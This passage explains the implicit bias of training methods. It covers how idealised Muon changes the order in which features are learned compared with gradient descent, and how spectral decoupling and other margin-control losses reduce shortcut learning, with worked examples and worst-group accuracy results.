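Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It averages the gradient over recent steps, then uses a fast approximation to replace every non-zero singular value of that average with 1. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies an idealised version that skips the averaging and computes the singular value decomposition exactly.

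With small steps, idealised Muon moves a single linear readout w toward the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent does. The gradient is a matrix with one row, whose only singular value is its length, so Muon divides the gradient by its length. This changes the speed of w but not its path.

When a classifier has several outputs, the relevant measure of size is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Among steps with the same largest singular value, Muon's lowers the loss fastest, just as sign descent's does among steps with the same largest coordinate. Such methods generally maximise a margin that uses the same measure of size.

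The difference is large in a two-layer linear network with small starting weights. Under idealised Muon, the weights of every mode grow at the same constant rate. A mode's strength is the product of its weights in the two layers, so it grows like t² and reaches its final value s at time √s. If two modes have final strengths 3 and 1, both reach a strength of 1 at t = 1, which completes the weak mode, and the strong mode finishes at t = 1.73. Under gradient descent, the weak mode had barely begun to grow when the strong one was nearly complete.

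Dragutinović and colleagues give three tasks on which losing this order can hurt performance. In the first, a convolutional network classifies handwritten digits, and each training image has an added pixel whose position reveals the label. When the pixel was faint, the SGD network reached a higher peak accuracy than the Muon network on digits without the pixel, because SGD learned the digit shapes first and Muon learned both features together. When the pixel was bright, it became the dominant feature for SGD, and Muon did better. An optimiser without simplicity bias therefore helps when the shortcut is strong but can do worse when it is weak.

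The second task tests whether a network learns a rule that several kinds of data share. Seven input formats and seven output formats all encode the same mapping from four numbers to four vectors. A linear network has a separate layer for each format and one shared layer in the middle, and training covers only 14 of the 49 possible input-output format pairings. SGD and idealised Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right output for the other 35, and its shared layer had an approximate rank of four, the smallest that can represent the mapping. The Muon network had a higher effective rank and did poorly on the unseen pairings.

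The third task uses a small transformer that continues sequences around a cycle of eight numbers, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. It was trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. When trained with SGD, but not with Muon, it predicted steps of −2 almost as well as steps of 2. Muon also spread the computation more evenly across the attention heads.

In the last two tasks, the simple solution is the one that generalises, so learning everything at once removes a useful bias. Dragutinović and colleagues designed these tasks to show this trade-off and trained only small models, so their results do not show how often it occurs in large language models. SGD is often too unstable on those models to serve as a comparison.

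### Penalising large scores

A different loss can change where training ends even with ordinary gradient descent. Spectral decoupling, the remedy proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared scores. Since the squared score equals the squared margin, the loss is

Σ log(1 + e^(−m)) + (κ/2)·Σ m².

Each example now pulls on w with strength 1/(1 + e^m) − κm. The strength falls to zero at a finite margin m (1.63 for κ = 0.1) and is negative beyond it.

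With weight decay, the margins at the minimum are ZZᵀq/κ, where the rows of Z are the label-signed inputs and q holds the residual weights, so each example's margin depends on the residual weights of others. With the new penalty, setting the gradient to zero gives κZᵀZw = Zᵀq. Writing Z = USVᵀ, the margins become

Zw = (1/κ)·U S S⁻² S Uᵀq = (1/κ)·UUᵀq.

The feature strengths in S cancel. If the examples are linearly independent, as they usually are in the very wide networks that the theory covers, UUᵀ is the identity. The dual equation is then

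dq/dt = η·[log((1 − q)/q) − q/κ],

and each example's residual weight evolves independently. With more examples than coordinates, UUᵀ is only a projection and some coupling remains.

In the two-point example of starvation, both margins now settle at the same value m. The second weight is then 0.1m whatever the scale of the first coordinate, so the first coordinate no longer starves the second.

The penalty has no gradient at w = 0, so it does not affect the first step, and the shortcut in the four-point problem starts with the same advantage. But the loss now has a finite minimum at which the shortcut's weight is zero. For κ = 0.1, with the loss averaged over the examples, the shortcut's contribution eventually decays exponentially with a time constant of about 13, whereas under the ordinary loss it never disappears.

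Spectral decoupling cannot help in the (3, 1) case because w stays on the same line under any loss that depends only on the margin.

For a linear readout on centred inputs, the new penalty is κn/2 times wᵀMw, where n is the number of examples. Holstege and colleagues point out that spectral decoupling is then the same problem as logistic regression on whitened inputs with ordinary weight decay. Both have the same minimum, but gradient descent takes a different path to it in each case.

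One experiment in *Gradient Starvation* used coloured digits, with 25% of the labels wrong. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but in only 10% of test examples. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. However, this benchmark uses the test data to tune the settings. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour. On images with colour but no digit, it followed the colour as often as the ordinary network did, but less confidently, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

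On the CelebA hair-colour task, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The version used there pulls the scores towards a target value instead of zero and has four tuned settings.

### Making all margins equal

Puli and colleagues explain the success of spectral decoupling differently. They show that their linear shortcut problem violates an assumption of the theory in *Gradient Starvation*, yet spectral decoupling still works on it. They argue that the method works because it favours uniform margins. A readout that relies on the shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than minority examples, and penalising large margins discourages this difference.

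Their theorem covers the same data as their shortcut result. If the number of coordinates d is smaller than the number of examples n and every training example has the same positive margin b, then w has weight b on the reliable coordinate and zero on every other coordinate.

The proof compares w with w₀, the readout with weight b on the reliable coordinate alone. Both give every example a margin of b, so w − w₀ gives every training input a score of zero. With more examples than coordinates, and at least one minority example, only the zero vector does that, so w = w₀. Holstege and colleagues use the same theorem to show that the whitened maximum-margin readout ignores the shortcut on these data.

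With more coordinates than examples, many readouts have uniform margins, and some of them use the shortcut. Puli and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on weight decay to choose the shortest one, but that can be a bad choice. The extra-variance formula can be used to estimate when this happens. Each noise coordinate has variance 1 here, so V equals the number of noise coordinates and the extra variance is ψ − 1, which does not shrink as n grows. For n = 1,000, 2,000 coordinates and a shortcut of scale 10, the reliable coordinate contributes about 0.27 to the shortest readout with uniform margins and the shortcut contributes about 0.58, so the readout misclassifies most new minority examples. For the same n and scale, the shortcut contributes more than the reliable coordinate once d exceeds about 1,460.

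Puli and colleagues propose four margin-control losses, each of which is lowest at a finite margin:

- The damped loss applies the logistic loss to m/(1 + e^(m/T)) instead of m, where T is a constant. This quantity peaks at 0.278T, when m is about 1.28T. (They give 0.278T as the best margin, but that is the value after damping.)
- The stitched loss is the logistic loss up to a margin u. Beyond u it is the logistic loss of 2u − m, so it rises again as a mirror image.
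- The logarithmic penalty adds λ·log(1 + m²) to the logistic loss.
- Spectral decoupling adds λm².

They compared these losses with ordinary training and with Just Train Twice, which trains one model to find likely minority examples, then trains a second model with more weight on those examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. They chose the settings using group labels in the validation data for the upper half of the table and only class labels for the lower half.

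| Method and tuning | CelebA | Water birds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Just Train Twice, group labels | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Four margin-control losses, group labels | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Ordinary loss, class labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice, class labels | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Four margin-control losses, class labels | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

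The gains are consistent but based on only two runs, and on CelebA the results with the ordinary loss varied by 9.4 points. Tuning also matters a great deal. On CelebA's worst group, the ordinary network scored 40.4% in *Gradient Starvation*, while the tuned one here scored 72.8%. Spectral decoupling scored 83.2% there and 81.4% here, so its advantage shrank from 43 points to 9, mostly because the baseline improved.

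Puli and colleagues also attribute much of the effect of tuning to margins. Large learning rates and strong weight decay keep the margins from growing during training, so ordinary training with these settings acts partly like training with a margin-control loss.

### When is equal treatment desirable?

High variance is sometimes the only thing that distinguishes a useful feature from noise. In one setup, each of 1,000 training examples has 990 coordinates, all with variance 1. One coordinate always equals the true label, the other 989 are noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. After one step of gradient descent, the classifier labels 79% of new examples correctly. One step gives about 55% accuracy after whitening the data with the sample covariance, and 51% with sign descent on the original data.

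Whitening fails here because the true covariance is already the same in every direction, so it only corrects for chance variation in the sample. Sign descent also fails, because it takes the same size step on every coordinate. A noise coordinate typically has a chance correlation of about 0.03 with the label, compared with 0.8 for the useful coordinate, so gradient descent takes a much larger step on the useful one.

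Starvation can be useful for the same reason. *Gradient Starvation* points out that if the dominant features also predict well on the test data, failing to learn the weaker ones protects a network from overfitting. Treating features equally is more attractive when the weak features carry real information, there are enough examples to estimate them, and the dominant feature may stop being predictive after training.

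Setting A = (M + cI)^(−1/2) gives a compromise between plain gradient descent and full whitening. The first step is then along (M + cI)⁻¹z̄, which is the whitened direction when c = 0 and approaches the plain gradient descent direction as c grows. For balanced classes with opposite means, early stopping approximately follows the same family of directions, with 4/t in place of c.

Held-out data can help choose c to guard against noise, because a readout that has fitted noise makes more errors on new examples. Held-out data from the same source as the training data are much less useful against a shortcut. If the shortcut agrees with the label 99.9% of the time, a readout that uses only the shortcut still gets 99.9% of the held-out examples right.
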